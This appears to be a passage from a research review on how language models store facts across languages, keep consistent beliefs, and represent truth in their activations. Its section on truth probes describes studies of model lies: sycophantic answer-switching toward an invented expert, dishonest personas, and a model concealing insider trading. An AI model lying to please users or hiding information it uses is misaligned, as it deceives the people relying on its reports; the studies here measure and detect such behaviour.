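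Ifergan and colleagues then ran the test for double records that the previous section described for a bilingual person. They edited a model's weights so that it gave a false answer in one language, such as a wrong birthplace for Alan Turing, then asked the same question in other languages. The false answer often spread between languages with the same script, such as French and Italian or Russian and Bulgarian, but seldom between scripts. When BLOOM, the most multilingual of the models, answered correctly in one language, it also answered correctly in a language with another script 36% of the time, but an edit carried over only 8.4% of the time. Correct answers in two languages can therefore come from two records. However, an edit may sometimes change only how the model retrieves a fact from a particular wording, and not the stored fact itself.

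*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tested this without editing the model, using facts that a model had probably met in only one language. It took Wikipedia articles that existed in just one of 12 languages, wrote 384 questions about them and translated each question into the other 11. For example, only the German Wikipedia had an article on Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt's films. When the best models of early 2025 answered a question correctly in its original language, they also answered it correctly in the other languages about two thirds of the time. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, this rate ranged from 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese to 100% from German to Indonesian, which both use Latin letters.

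That score understates transfer. A model that answers a question correctly half the time in every language would get only half of its German successes right again in Japanese, even though language makes no difference to it. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, corrected for this by asking every question ten times in each language and fitting the line t = ms, where s is a model's success rate on a question in the original language and t is its average rate in the others. If language makes no difference, m is 1. For the two sizes of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, the older score was 53.5% and 61%, while m was about 0.82 for both. So some of the apparent failure to transfer came from recall that was unreliable in any language.

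Some of it was real, and progress has been uneven. Bajpai and colleagues tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. The median m rose from 0.90 in older models to 0.97 in newer ones on school mathematics, and from 0.75 to 0.93 on exam questions that mix reasoning with general knowledge. The study found no such improvement on ECLeKTic's obscure facts. Script mattered only for these questions, where m averaged 0.79 between languages that share a script and 0.62 between languages that don't.

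Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, found that script explains nearly all of the gap in accuracy between languages. They tested five open models that reason before they answer, and adjusted for how well each model reads each language. Models were 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the question was in the same script as the original source. After accounting for script, they detected no additional effect from using the same language. One cause seems to be that models don't recognise names written in another script. When they began Qwen3-235B's reasoning with the name in the source's script, the accuracy gap between same-script and cross-script questions shrank from 6.6 points to 4.1. The remaining gap might exist because the model stores facts separately for each script, or because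 this hint doesn't remove every obstacle to retrieving them.

Other hints improve transfer more. When Goldman and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash which language a fact came from, its transfer score rose from 62.3% to 70%. Adding the title of the Wikipedia article raised it to 75.8%, but a title can reveal the answer, and for the question about Brad Pitt's voice the title is the answer. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) describes a test that avoids this problem. Reasoning in the language of the question improved transfer on ECLeKTic by 6 points, while switching to other languages improved it by 15 with the same amount of compute. Switching languages supplied no new facts, so the additional correct answers must have come from the weights.

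A model can give different answers in different languages even if its weights don't store facts separately for each language. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put two documents in the prompt, one in English and one in another language, about events too recent to be in the models' training data. If only one document contained the relevant fact, commercial models used it whichever language the question was in. If the documents contradicted each other, models tended to follow the one in the language of the question.

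### Evidence that models share

In 2025 Anthropic traced how Claude answers when asked for the opposite of "small" in different languages. The same internal features (patterns of activation that stand for a concept) represented smallness and oppositeness in English, French and Chinese. They activated a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. Sharing between languages increased with model size, and was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models trained for the study also used the same circuits for equivalent questions in different languages, and that changing a small set of features in the final layers switched the language of the output.

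The exact amount of sharing is uncertain. Jermyn and Gurnee found in *Features & In-context learning* that translations of a text appear to share more features the longer the text is, possibly because weak and meaningless activations inflate the count. A larger problem is that "small" is a very common word in every major language, so a network has many chances to connect its translations, but hardly any to connect a German voice actor with the Japanese spelling of his name. Shared concepts fit the near-perfect transfer in mathematics that Bajpai and colleagues measured, and they make it possible for a fact to cross between languages, but they don't guarantee that any particular fact will.

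Models can also combine facts they learned from separate documents. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as "Kevin's favourite programming language is Python". When asked who created Kevin's favourite programming language, the models often answered correctly without writing out any steps. They had learned who created Python in pretraining and Kevin's preference in fine-tuning, so they could use the new fact together with what they already knew.

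The same models failed to combine two new facts learned from separate documents. After training on one document stating that Russ is married to Hay and another stating that Hay was born in a city called Showing, they could repeat each fact but named the birthplace of Russ's spouse correctly no more often than chance. They succeeded if both facts had appeared in one training document, or if they wrote down the intermediate step. The order of the layers may be a cause, because a network has to find Hay before it can look up her birthplace, and it can't do this if it stores the birthplace in an earlier layer than the marriage. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in a usable order, and the models should have done far better than chance. Balesni and colleagues also forced the marriages into early layers and the birthplaces into later ones, which didn't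 help.

A model's failure to combine two facts is poor evidence that it stores them separately. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) designed a network that processes its input twice and feeds the intermediate name from the first pass into the second. When trained only on the answers, two of its three versions solved new two-step questions almost perfectly. With training on every token, as in real language models, this ability appeared and then declined, even though the network could still recall both facts.

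Models combine facts much more reliably when the facts are in the prompt than when they must be recalled from the weights. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", with written reasoning turned off. It used only facts that the model could recall individually. The three models with detailed results, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, combined two facts from memory in 37% to 64% of cases. When the prompt stated the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 decoys, all three succeeded every time.

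### Separate storage or poor retrieval

If a fact appears only in German text, a model stores at most one record of it, and if the model can't use that record to answer a question in Japanese, the problem is retrieval. A fact that appears in both languages may be stored twice, but ECLeKTic excludes such facts. Evidence of duplicate records comes from the experiments with disguised vocabularies, the edits by Ifergan and colleagues, and the two-way training methods that Coda-Forno and colleagues examined, all of which involve small or older models.

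For large models working in one language, poor retrieval accounts for most of the failures. In Calderon and colleagues' test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 hadn't stored 2% to 5% of the facts, and they couldn't directly recall several times as many that they had stored. It is less certain how many failures across scripts are due to retrieval. Giving hints or going through another language recovers a good part of the missing facts, so at least that share is due to retrieval. The rest could be too, if no one has yet found the right hints. Models probably also store some facts twice, mainly those that appeared often in two scripts during training, but the duplicates would cause few wrong answers as long as they agree.

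Shared storage is therefore false as a general claim about these models, though it holds for most well-known facts. Step-by-step reasoning brings the models closer to shared storage. In models built for thinking, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues had found were stored but not directly recalled, compared with 5% to 20% of those that weren't stored. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model find what it already has. It also puts intermediate results into the text, where models combine facts much more reliably. But reasoning only helps when the model has something to start from. All five models that Bandarkar and colleagues tested reasoned before answering, almost always in English, and a difference in script still lowered their scores by 12 to 13 points. Fine-tuning two of them to consider how a name might have changed in translation gave only modest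 gains.

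## Whether one degree of belief explains a model's answers

A model behaves coherently only if a single set of probabilities explains everything it says and does. It would be incoherent if it put a patient's chance of kidney disease at 25% but consistently turned down bets worth taking at any chance above 20%. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models for this kind of mismatch. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 1,500 cases and checked whether one probability per case could account for all 16 answers.

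### Sixteen questions about one case

The cases come in three groups of 500, and each case centers on one yes-or-no question. In the first group, the model reads the profile of a patient from a US health survey who may have chronic kidney disease. The second group consists of games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, the model forecasts which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher average response.

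For three of the 16 prompts, the model estimates how likely a "yes" is by giving a number, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or one of five ranges. For the other 13, it makes a decision. One of these is just a question, such as whether the patient should have a screening test. The other 12 add a rule. Four give a probability above which to act, four offer a bet, and four specify how much worse one kind of error is than the other. The model answers each prompt separately, so it can't copy its earlier answers.

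Smolin and Wilder suppose that behind the 16 answers is a hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief that the answer is "yes". For each decision they assume that

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β·logit(z)

The decision a is 1 if the model acts (screens the patient or takes the bet) and 0 if it does not. Pr(a = 1 | z) is the probability that the model acts when its degree of belief is z. The decision is probabilistic because the software picks the model's words partly at random. The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, negative below that and positive above.

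The coefficient β measures how sharply the decision depends on the belief. It has to be positive, so that a stronger belief in kidney disease never makes screening less likely. The constant α shifts the value of z at which the model switches from not acting to acting. At that value, Pr(a = 1 | z) is one half and the logit of z is −α/β. Each decision prompt has its own α and β, and only z varies between patients. When a prompt asks for a numerical probability, the model's answers should scatter around z, which ties this hidden number to the probability scale.

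The test is meaningful only if the formula is simple. With a complicated enough formula, a single number could reproduce any behaviour. For instance, its first decimal digit could encode the first answer and its second digit could encode the second. Using a curve that can only rise with z prevents this.

### Why prediction is a real test

The formula, like a probe, has to be tested on new data, so Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β on one set of cases and tested them on another. For each new patient, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. Then they inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. If a model's likelihood answers were unrelated to its decisions, these predictions would be no better than guesses.

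The researchers also tested whether giving each case a second hidden number would better predict a model's answers. It would if, for example, a model treated elderly patients as high-risk when reporting a probability but as low-risk when deciding whom to screen, because one number per patient couldn't capture both. The second number made almost no difference for any of the nine models in any of the three domains. This suggests that weaker models' erratic answers came mostly from noise rather than a second, competing belief.

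The test misses disagreement caused by a bias that is the same in all cases, because each prompt has its own α, which can absorb the bias. A model that always requires better odds before it takes a bet would still appear to have a single z. To find such biases, Smolin and Wilder compared prompts that should have the same switching point.

### A bet, a threshold and a cost

If a bet gains r points when the patient has kidney disease and loses one point otherwise, its expected value is z·r − (1 − z), where z is the model's probability that the patient has the disease. This is positive when z is greater than 1/(r + 1), so the bet is worth taking when z is above 33.3% at r = 2 and above 20% at r = 4. A model with z = 25% should refuse the first bet and accept the second.

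A prompt can pose the same choice as an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease, z, is at least some threshold, such as 33.3% or 20%, or as a statement that missing a sick patient is r times as bad as screening a healthy one. With the second wording, the expected loss is z·r from not screening and 1 − z from screening, so screening is better when z is above 1/(1 + r). The two wordings should therefore produce the same behaviour when r = 2 replaces the 33.3% threshold or r = 4 replaces the 20% threshold.

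| Version of the choice, with z = 0.25 | r = 2 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet | Expected value −0.25: refuse | Expected value +0.25: accept |
| Threshold | 25% is below 33.3%: don't screen | 25% is above 20%: screen |
| Error costs | 0.50 for not screening, 0.75 for screening: don't screen | 1.00 for not screening, 0.75 for screening: screen |

A real model will sometimes deviate, and a higher β means it does so less often. If a model with z = 0.25 has exactly the right switching points and β is 5, the formula gives it an 81% chance of accepting the bet at r = 4 and a 12% chance at r = 2. If β is 1, the chances are 57% and 40%, so its decisions are only weak evidence of what it believes.

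### Results for weak and strong models

Smolin and Wilder scored the predictions by concordance, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two options. Concordance is the chance that the prediction correctly ranks two cases in which the model gave different answers. Predictions for the most capable models scored roughly 0.8 to 0.95, and scores were lower for less capable models. For the most capable models, the formula, when fitted on two kinds of rule and two of the domains, also predicted decisions under the remaining kind of rule in the remaining domain with nearly perfect AUROC.

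The weaker models showed clear framing effects, with switching points that depended on whether a choice was presented as a bet, a threshold or a pair of costs. Bets often required a stronger belief. Such a model with z = 0.25 might screen a patient under a 20% threshold but refuse the equivalent bet. The number it reports and the rule in the prompt are therefore not enough to determine what it does. This isn't necessarily irrational, since a cautious person might do the same. These effects were largely absent in the strongest model.

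For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% as much above-chance predictive power as all the other answers combined. This matters for honesty tests such as MASK, because identifying a lie requires a measure of what the model believes. In an earlier paper, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for information that models use but don't report. Suppose a model gives two patients the same 30% chance of disease but recommends treatment only for the one who turns out to be ill. If this happens regularly, the model's decisions draw on information missing from its stated probabilities. The researchers found such gaps on diagnostic tasks in four medical settings, though the gaps were small for the strongest models.

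### Coherence without a shared store

None of this shows that a model stores its facts in one place. Every prompt contained the full patient profile, game transcript or description of the experiment, so the model only had to draw general knowledge from its weights, such as the fact that kidney disease becomes more common with age. One z would fit all its answers even if the network stored that fact in two matching copies.

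Accuracy alone can also produce agreement. If a capable model works out each of the 16 answers separately and gets most of them roughly right, the answers will fit together whether or not they share an intermediate estimate. This may explain part of the trend with capability.

The prompts are also more alike than their number suggests, because almost all of them name the uncertain event or ask for a choice that plainly depends on it. A harder test would use a task that doesn't ask about the disease, such as recommending a painkiller to the same patient. Ibuprofen can harm diseased kidneys, so researchers could check whether the model's choice follows z.

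None of the 16 prompts sets a persona. The Werewolf prompts show the game from one player's position, but the model's task is to analyze the game, not to speak as that player. Every answer comes from the default assistant, so the high scores don't show whether a model playing Aristotle would have the same z for the Earth's motion, or for anything else.

### The same case, reasoned through again

Smolin and Wilder found that even the default assistant is unified only up to a point. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases from each domain, five separate times per case, without having to give a number. They then asked for a probability five times from the end of each chain of reasoning, which gave 25 answers per case.

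About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences in the model's chain of reasoning. The other half arose afterwards, when the model produced different numbers from the same reasoning. The evidence was identical in all 25 runs, and the chains differed only because the software samples words at random. One chain might focus on the patient's age and another on the normal blood pressure, and the model then gives an answer consistent with that chain.

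The one-half is a share of the variation and doesn't measure its size. Separate instances still had much in common. When Smolin and Wilder inferred z from one chain and used it to predict answers that followed a different chain, the predictions were typically better than chance. Evidence from the same chain usually gave better predictions, sometimes by a wide margin. That advantage also answers part of the worry about thermometers, because when answers depart together from the model's usual view of a case, the case alone can't explain their agreement. However, the text of the reasoning connects these answers, since the model can read it when giving each one.

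A model's weights store knowledge and ways of drawing inferences, which each instance uses to work out a degree of belief when a question requires one. The weights are unlikely to contain a ready-made degree of belief about a patient who is new to the model. Philosophers disagree about whether the belief belongs to the weights, the instance or the persona. Knowing both the model and the reasoning it has just written helps predict its behaviour.

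### Related events in separate chats

The laws of probability also connect different events, and Smolin and Wilder studied only one event per case. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than at least 90%. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested models on this rule and two others. The probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes must add up to one, and the same event must get the same probability under different descriptions. They wrote ten scenarios for each rule, based on forecasting questions about real future events.

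When Filbry and colleagues asked for each probability in a separate chat, models broke the rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Asked for all the related probabilities in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in only one of 30, so the models evidently know the rules. The researchers conclude that separate chats lack a "persistent common representation".

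That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. The criterion is whether someone could make a guaranteed profit by betting against the model's numbers, and in principle a difference between 30% and 31% is enough. A model whose stated probabilities scattered around a fixed z would often fail this test, even though that z explained its answers well. Success within a single chat is also weak evidence of a common representation, because the model's earlier numbers are in its context and it can generate later ones to fit them. The two studies are compatible if separate instances share a rough estimate and each produces its own exact figure.

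### Mistakes that change with the question

Correct answers can agree even if they come from different representations, because they all match the same facts, so shared mistakes are better evidence of a common source. If a model names the wrong country when asked where a city is, and repeats the error when giving travel advice, both answers probably come from one wrong representation. Wolfram and Schein applied this idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*. The model's mistakes stayed the same when they rephrased or translated a prompt. But substantially different prompts that relied on the same information often gave inconsistent results, and Wolfram and Schein suggest that the model's answers may not reflect a single universal world model.

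Stability under translation fits the finding that well-known concepts are largely shared between languages. The inconsistency is harder to interpret, because GPT-4o could have had separate representations for different tasks or one representation that some prompts retrieved and others didn't, as happened with many of the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested. A model that fails to retrieve a fact has to guess, and there is no reason for its guess to match the mistake it makes elsewhere. GPT-4o is also far behind current models, and coherence improves with capability when the facts of a case are in the prompt. Smolin and Wilder didn't test whether coherence improves as much when a model must recall the facts itself, which is the more important question for a shared world model.

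### A secret that nobody wrote down

Some hidden states don't last even within one conversation. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models play a version of twenty questions. A model saw ten numbers, or ten things such as animals and landmarks, secretly chose one, and answered yes-or-no questions about it. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had chosen, so the question didn't affect the real game.

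The models changed their chosen item at least once in nearly every game. GPT-4o switched its number on 43% of turns and its object on 23%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet named a different number every time. The replies could still look consistent, because a model that switches from a polar bear to a panda may have given only answers that are true of both. Luo and colleagues set the models without reasoning to always produce the most probable word, so randomness doesn't explain why those models switched. Switching was no longer a problem when the conversation stated the chosen item.

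*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that helps explain this. Suppose the answers so far fit both a polar bear and a panda, and the next question is whether the animal eats bamboo. The right reply depends on which animal is the secret, but the model's reply depends only on the conversation, which is the same in both cases, so it can't be right in both. Models that reason privately before replying have the same problem because standard chat systems discard that reasoning after each turn. When Baldelli and colleagues gave models private notes that carried over between turns, the models could keep a secret.

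The proof doesn't rule out a model that works out its choice from the opening message alone, for instance by always taking the third item on the list, and so arrives at the same choice every turn. The drift shows that models don't do this reliably. Their "choice" depends on everything said since, including the other player's questions. This is a problem when a model plays a patient so that a medical student can practise diagnosis, which Baldelli and colleagues also tested. But the drift is poor evidence about factual beliefs, because nothing outside the conversation determines which animal the model picked, whereas a great deal of training text bears on whether the Earth moves.

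### Opinions after a long conversation

The views a model brings to a conversation can also shift during it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions, gave them a long task and then asked again. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions on moral dilemmas and on whether to answer risky requests after ten rounds of debate with another model. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on political questions after reading up to 80,000 words of political writing, and 10.8% after doing its own web research.

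These figures probably overstate how easily a model would change its mind about a plain fact. Moral and political questions often have no settled answer, and Geng and colleagues chose risky requests on which two models already disagreed. A model can also coherently change its mind after hearing an argument, since a single degree of belief can change. But better information doesn't seem to have caused the shifts that followed reading. Hiding the sentences most relevant to a question didn't consistently reduce the shifts, which suggests that a text's general slant matters more than its facts, unless the automatic search for relevant sentences missed some that mattered.

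Geng and colleagues also tested behaviour by giving models tasks in which the choice of tool implied a position, much as booking a vegan restaurant suggests support for veganism. Debate changed 24.9% of Claude Sonnet 4's stated positions and 40% of its choices, while GPT-5's stated positions changed more often than its choices. One degree of belief could produce this apparent split between what the models say and what they do. If z rose from 0.25 to 0.4, a model would start accepting the bet at r = 2 but would still say no when asked whether the event is more likely than not. To tell a split from a change in a single belief, researchers would need to ask many questions on each issue, before and after the debate, and fit a separate z to each set of answers.

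## Whether a model has one internal signal for truth

Researchers can't tell from agreement between a model's answers whether those answers share an internal estimate, so they look for a shared truth signal in the model's activations. They usually train a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones on one subject, such as cities, and test it on another, such as sums.

### The first truth directions

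Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that linear probes fitted to one set of simple statements often work on quite different sets. Wording could explain part of this result, so *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared their probes with classifiers given only the words. The training statements compared the sizes of two numbers, and the test statements translated Spanish words into English. The word-only classifier scored 0.49, no better than guessing, while Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 0.97 in models of both 13 and 70 billion parameters. The number comparisons contain no information about Spanish, so the probes must have picked up something that true statements on both subjects have in common.

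Other transfers failed badly. A probe fitted only to "larger than" statements scored 0.07 on "smaller than" statements in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in the larger model. At 0.07, the probe got nearly every statement backwards, probably because it had learned to detect whether the first number is larger, which makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false. Negation causes similar reversals, which Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained in 2024 with two directions. One separates true from false in any statement, and the other does so in affirmative statements but flips in negated ones.

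### What a failed transfer shows

Imagine a network whose activations consist of only two numbers. For each domain, let d be the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones. Suppose d is (1, 3) in domain A and (1, −3) in domain B. A probe w scores a statement by multiplying each activation by the matching number in w and adding the results. The gap between its average scores for true and false statements is therefore w·d, which is positive when true statements score higher on average.

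| Probe | Gap in A, d = (1, 3) | Gap in B, d = (1, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3), fitted to A | 10 | −8 |
| (1, −3), fitted to B | −8 | 10 |
| (2, 0), fitted to both | 2 | 2 |

The first number rises with truth in both domains, and a probe fitted to both finds it because the second numbers cancel when the two differences are added. A researcher who tests only the first two probes would miss this and conclude that the domains represent truth in opposite ways. So failed transfer between domains doesn't show that they lack a common truth direction. The joint probe has a smaller gap, 2 instead of 10, so noise can hide it more easily.

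It is just as easy to mistake separate signals for a common one. Suppose the differences are (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B, which have nothing in common. Each domain's probe gives a gap of zero in the other, but the probe (1, 1) gives a gap of +1 in both. In general, some probe has a gap of exactly +1 in every domain as long as no domain's difference is a combination of the others', and this condition is easy to meet in an activation space with thousands of dimensions. So a probe that succeeds after training on every domain shows that a single formula can read truth in all of them, but the network may still have a separate signal for each. Success on a subject that was absent from the training data is much better evidence of a common signal.

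### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer across a wide range of statements in Llama 3.3 70B. They distinguished five kinds of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
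- ethical, which covers whether an action is generally considered right

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements, half of them false, for each of the first four kinds, and the researchers removed poor ones. The 4,000 ethical examples came from an existing collection.

Ying and colleagues also built two sets of lies. The first set contained *sycophantic* lies, in which a model says what the user wants to hear. They asked the model science and mathematics questions and treated its answers as its own view. Then they asked again, adding the biography of an invented expert, such as a mathematician with a doctorate from Berkeley, who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the reply as a lie. They paired each lie with a case that used the same question and expert, but in which the expert favoured the model's original answer. For the second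 set, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so they counted the true statements as lies.

Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own set. Probes for the five kinds of truth also transferred well to one another, reaching 0.99 when trained on definitional statements and tested on empirical ones, but they scored only about 0.55 on both sets of lies. A probe trained on all the sets together did about as well on each set as the best individual probe.

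The transfer among the five kinds is good evidence for a shared signal, because each probe was trained on only one of them. Some of the transfer may come from similarities in how the statements were produced, since the same model wrote four of the sets and Ying and colleagues put the same request for a fact before each statement in those sets. But it is hard to see what quirk of wording would link statements about Frodo's journey to statements about the boiling point of water.

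The joint probe has to rank true statements above false ones in normal conversation and false ones above true ones when the model is pretending to be dishonest. It therefore can't be reading truth in the ordinary sense, which makes it less impressive than it first appears. It may track something like whether a reply fits the situation. The reversed labels also change the meaning of the 0.55. A probe that followed literal truth regardless of the instruction would have scored near 0 on the pretence set. A score close to 0.5 means that the direction that normally separates true statements from false ones barely separated them during the pretence. This is one of several signs that truth readings can shift within a conversation.

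### Comparing two probes

Researchers usually compare directions by their cosine, which is 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The truth directions for different subjects tend to have cosines near zero, and Azizian and colleagues argued in 2025 that the geometries of truth are orthogonal across tasks. But a cosine near zero does not show that two directions are unrelated. In the study by Ying and colleagues, most pairs of probes had a cosine near zero, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly.

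The ordinary cosine misleads because it gives every dimension equal weight. Llama's residual stream has 8,192 dimensions, but in these datasets nearly all the variation lies in fewer than 200 of them. Elsewhere, two probes can disagree completely without affecting any score. The *Mahalanobis cosine similarity* corrects for this:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which describes how much the activations vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. Suppose the probes are (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine is −0.92, so they look almost opposite. But if the activations have a variance of 1 in the first dimension and 0.001 in the second, with no correlation, the Mahalanobis cosine is 0.95. The probes give nearly the same scores because they differ only in the second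 dimension, where the activations barely vary.

The Mahalanobis cosine equals the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which helps explain why it predicts transfer so well. If B's own probe separates B's statements well and A's probe gives similar scores, then A's probe must separate them well too. Across pairs of datasets, a straight-line fit on the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

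Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, showed mathematically why the relation between AUROC and the Mahalanobis cosine is so close to a straight line. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false statements, divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve and the groups are equally large, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When B's own probe separates the groups very well, the Mahalanobis cosine is close to s/√(4 + s²). As s goes from 0 to 1, 2 and 3, the AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98, and the cosine from 0 to 0.45, 0.71 and 0.83. Both curves flatten at a similar rate, so one plotted against the other is nearly a straight line. The relation held in three models and on 24 datasets, some of them unrelated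 to truth.

This measure isn't useful for predicting whether a probe will work in a new domain, because computing it requires labelled statements from that domain, and anyone who has those can test the probe directly. It does show that a low ordinary cosine similarity is not evidence that a model represents truth separately for each subject.

### Removing directions one at a time

Ying and colleagues erased directions from the activations to find out which ones a probe relies on, since transfer scores don't reveal this. If v is a direction of length 1, replacing each activation vector x with x − (x·v)v removes everything that a linear probe could read along v and leaves the rest unchanged. They repeatedly fitted a probe to all domains together, erased its direction, and fitted another to what remained. The first five directions found this way all worked across the domains. The first one's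 accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test in which a model conceals insider trading.

After also erasing directions that only some domains shared, they fitted new probes to one domain at a time. Each probe still separated true from false in its own domain but did little better than chance on the others. In the two-number example, erasing the common direction (1, 0) leaves differences of (0, 3) and (0, −3), so a probe can still be fitted to either domain, but no single probe works for both.

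In another experiment, Ying and colleagues erased all the linear information that predicted one kind of truth, then fitted new probes to the other kinds. Each new probe worked perfectly on its own kind. It still transferred to some of the others but failed completely on the rest, and the pattern depended on which kind had been erased. By their estimate, most of the directions needed to produce these results are shared by three to six kinds of truth. They conclude that models have truth directions of every degree of generality, which is the "spectrum" in their title.

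The evidence for a general truth direction is weaker than it looks, because a joint probe can combine separate signals. A direction that works only on definitional statements may reflect how Gemini phrases false definitions rather than anything about the model being tested. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives some evidence against this second possibility. It compared how the truth directions for different categories of fact are arranged relative to one another in 14 small models. All 91 pairs of models agreed to some extent, with an average agreement of 0.80 after correction for measurement noise. Models trained by different companies therefore divide truth along similar lines, although quirks in the statements given to all of them could produce some of this agreement.

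### Layers, difficulty and direct questions

The reversal in the two-number example happens in real networks. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B to statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". The probes were nearly perfect on new statements of this kind from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia" was about 0, so they marked almost every true one as false. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

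The two directions that Bürger and colleagues described explain the change. At layer 7, the direction that flips under negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction, which does not flip, accounted for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for the larger share. Perhaps the early layers represent the association between Paris and France, and only later layers incorporate the word "not". Bürger and colleagues based their two-direction account on layer 12, so it may describe an intermediate stage of the computation more than the model's final representation of truth.

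A probe can also fail because the network hasn't worked out the answer. Poulis and colleagues used statements that take several steps to check, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. At layer 25, a probe fitted to lists of two cities scored 0.57 on these longer lists, while a probe fitted to the longer lists themselves scored 0.82. The first probe missed a signal that was there, which is evidence against a shared signal. Probes fitted to sums with two operations also did poorly on sums with three, scoring below 0.65. But when the prompt asked whether the sum was correct, even a probe fitted to three-operation sums scored only 0.59 on new ones, so there may have been little signal to find.

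One-step arithmetic provides some of the best evidence for a shared truth signal. A probe fitted to equations such as 37 + 15 = 52 scored 0.96 on average on the simple, negated and combined statements about cities, which have little in common with the equations besides being true or false. The study suggests that the model has a shared signal for statements it can check quickly, and that this signal is weak or takes another form when checking requires tracking intermediate results.

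Asking the model to judge a statement also affects the results of truth probes. When Poulis and colleagues placed "Is the following correct?" before a statement about cities and "Answer:" after it, the truth direction was almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statement. The ordinary cosine they used can miss real agreement, but probes fitted to bare statements also did much worse at some layers when the question was present. This may be because the network is already preparing a "yes" or "no" by the time it reaches "Answer:", so the probe picks up the coming reply as well as the truth of the statement. The question also improved some transfers. Probes for two-operation sums, which had transferred weakly to statements about cities, reached 0.96 when the question was included.

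### Larger models transfer better

Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones seem to represent truth more consistently. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements on six topics, including animals, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B. They succeeded on four in both Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five in the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six in its post-trained version.

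Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar. They also probed Llama 3.1 8B at layer 12, where the direction that flips under negation is still as strong as the general one, so some of its failures might disappear a few layers later. Even so, the trend fits Marks and Tegmark's results on number comparisons. As model size increased, their probes trained on "larger than" statements went from misclassifying almost all "smaller than" statements to doing slightly better than chance. Bao and colleagues also checked that the probes weren't creating the signal. When they replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers, probes for statements about animals scored 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 in the trained network.

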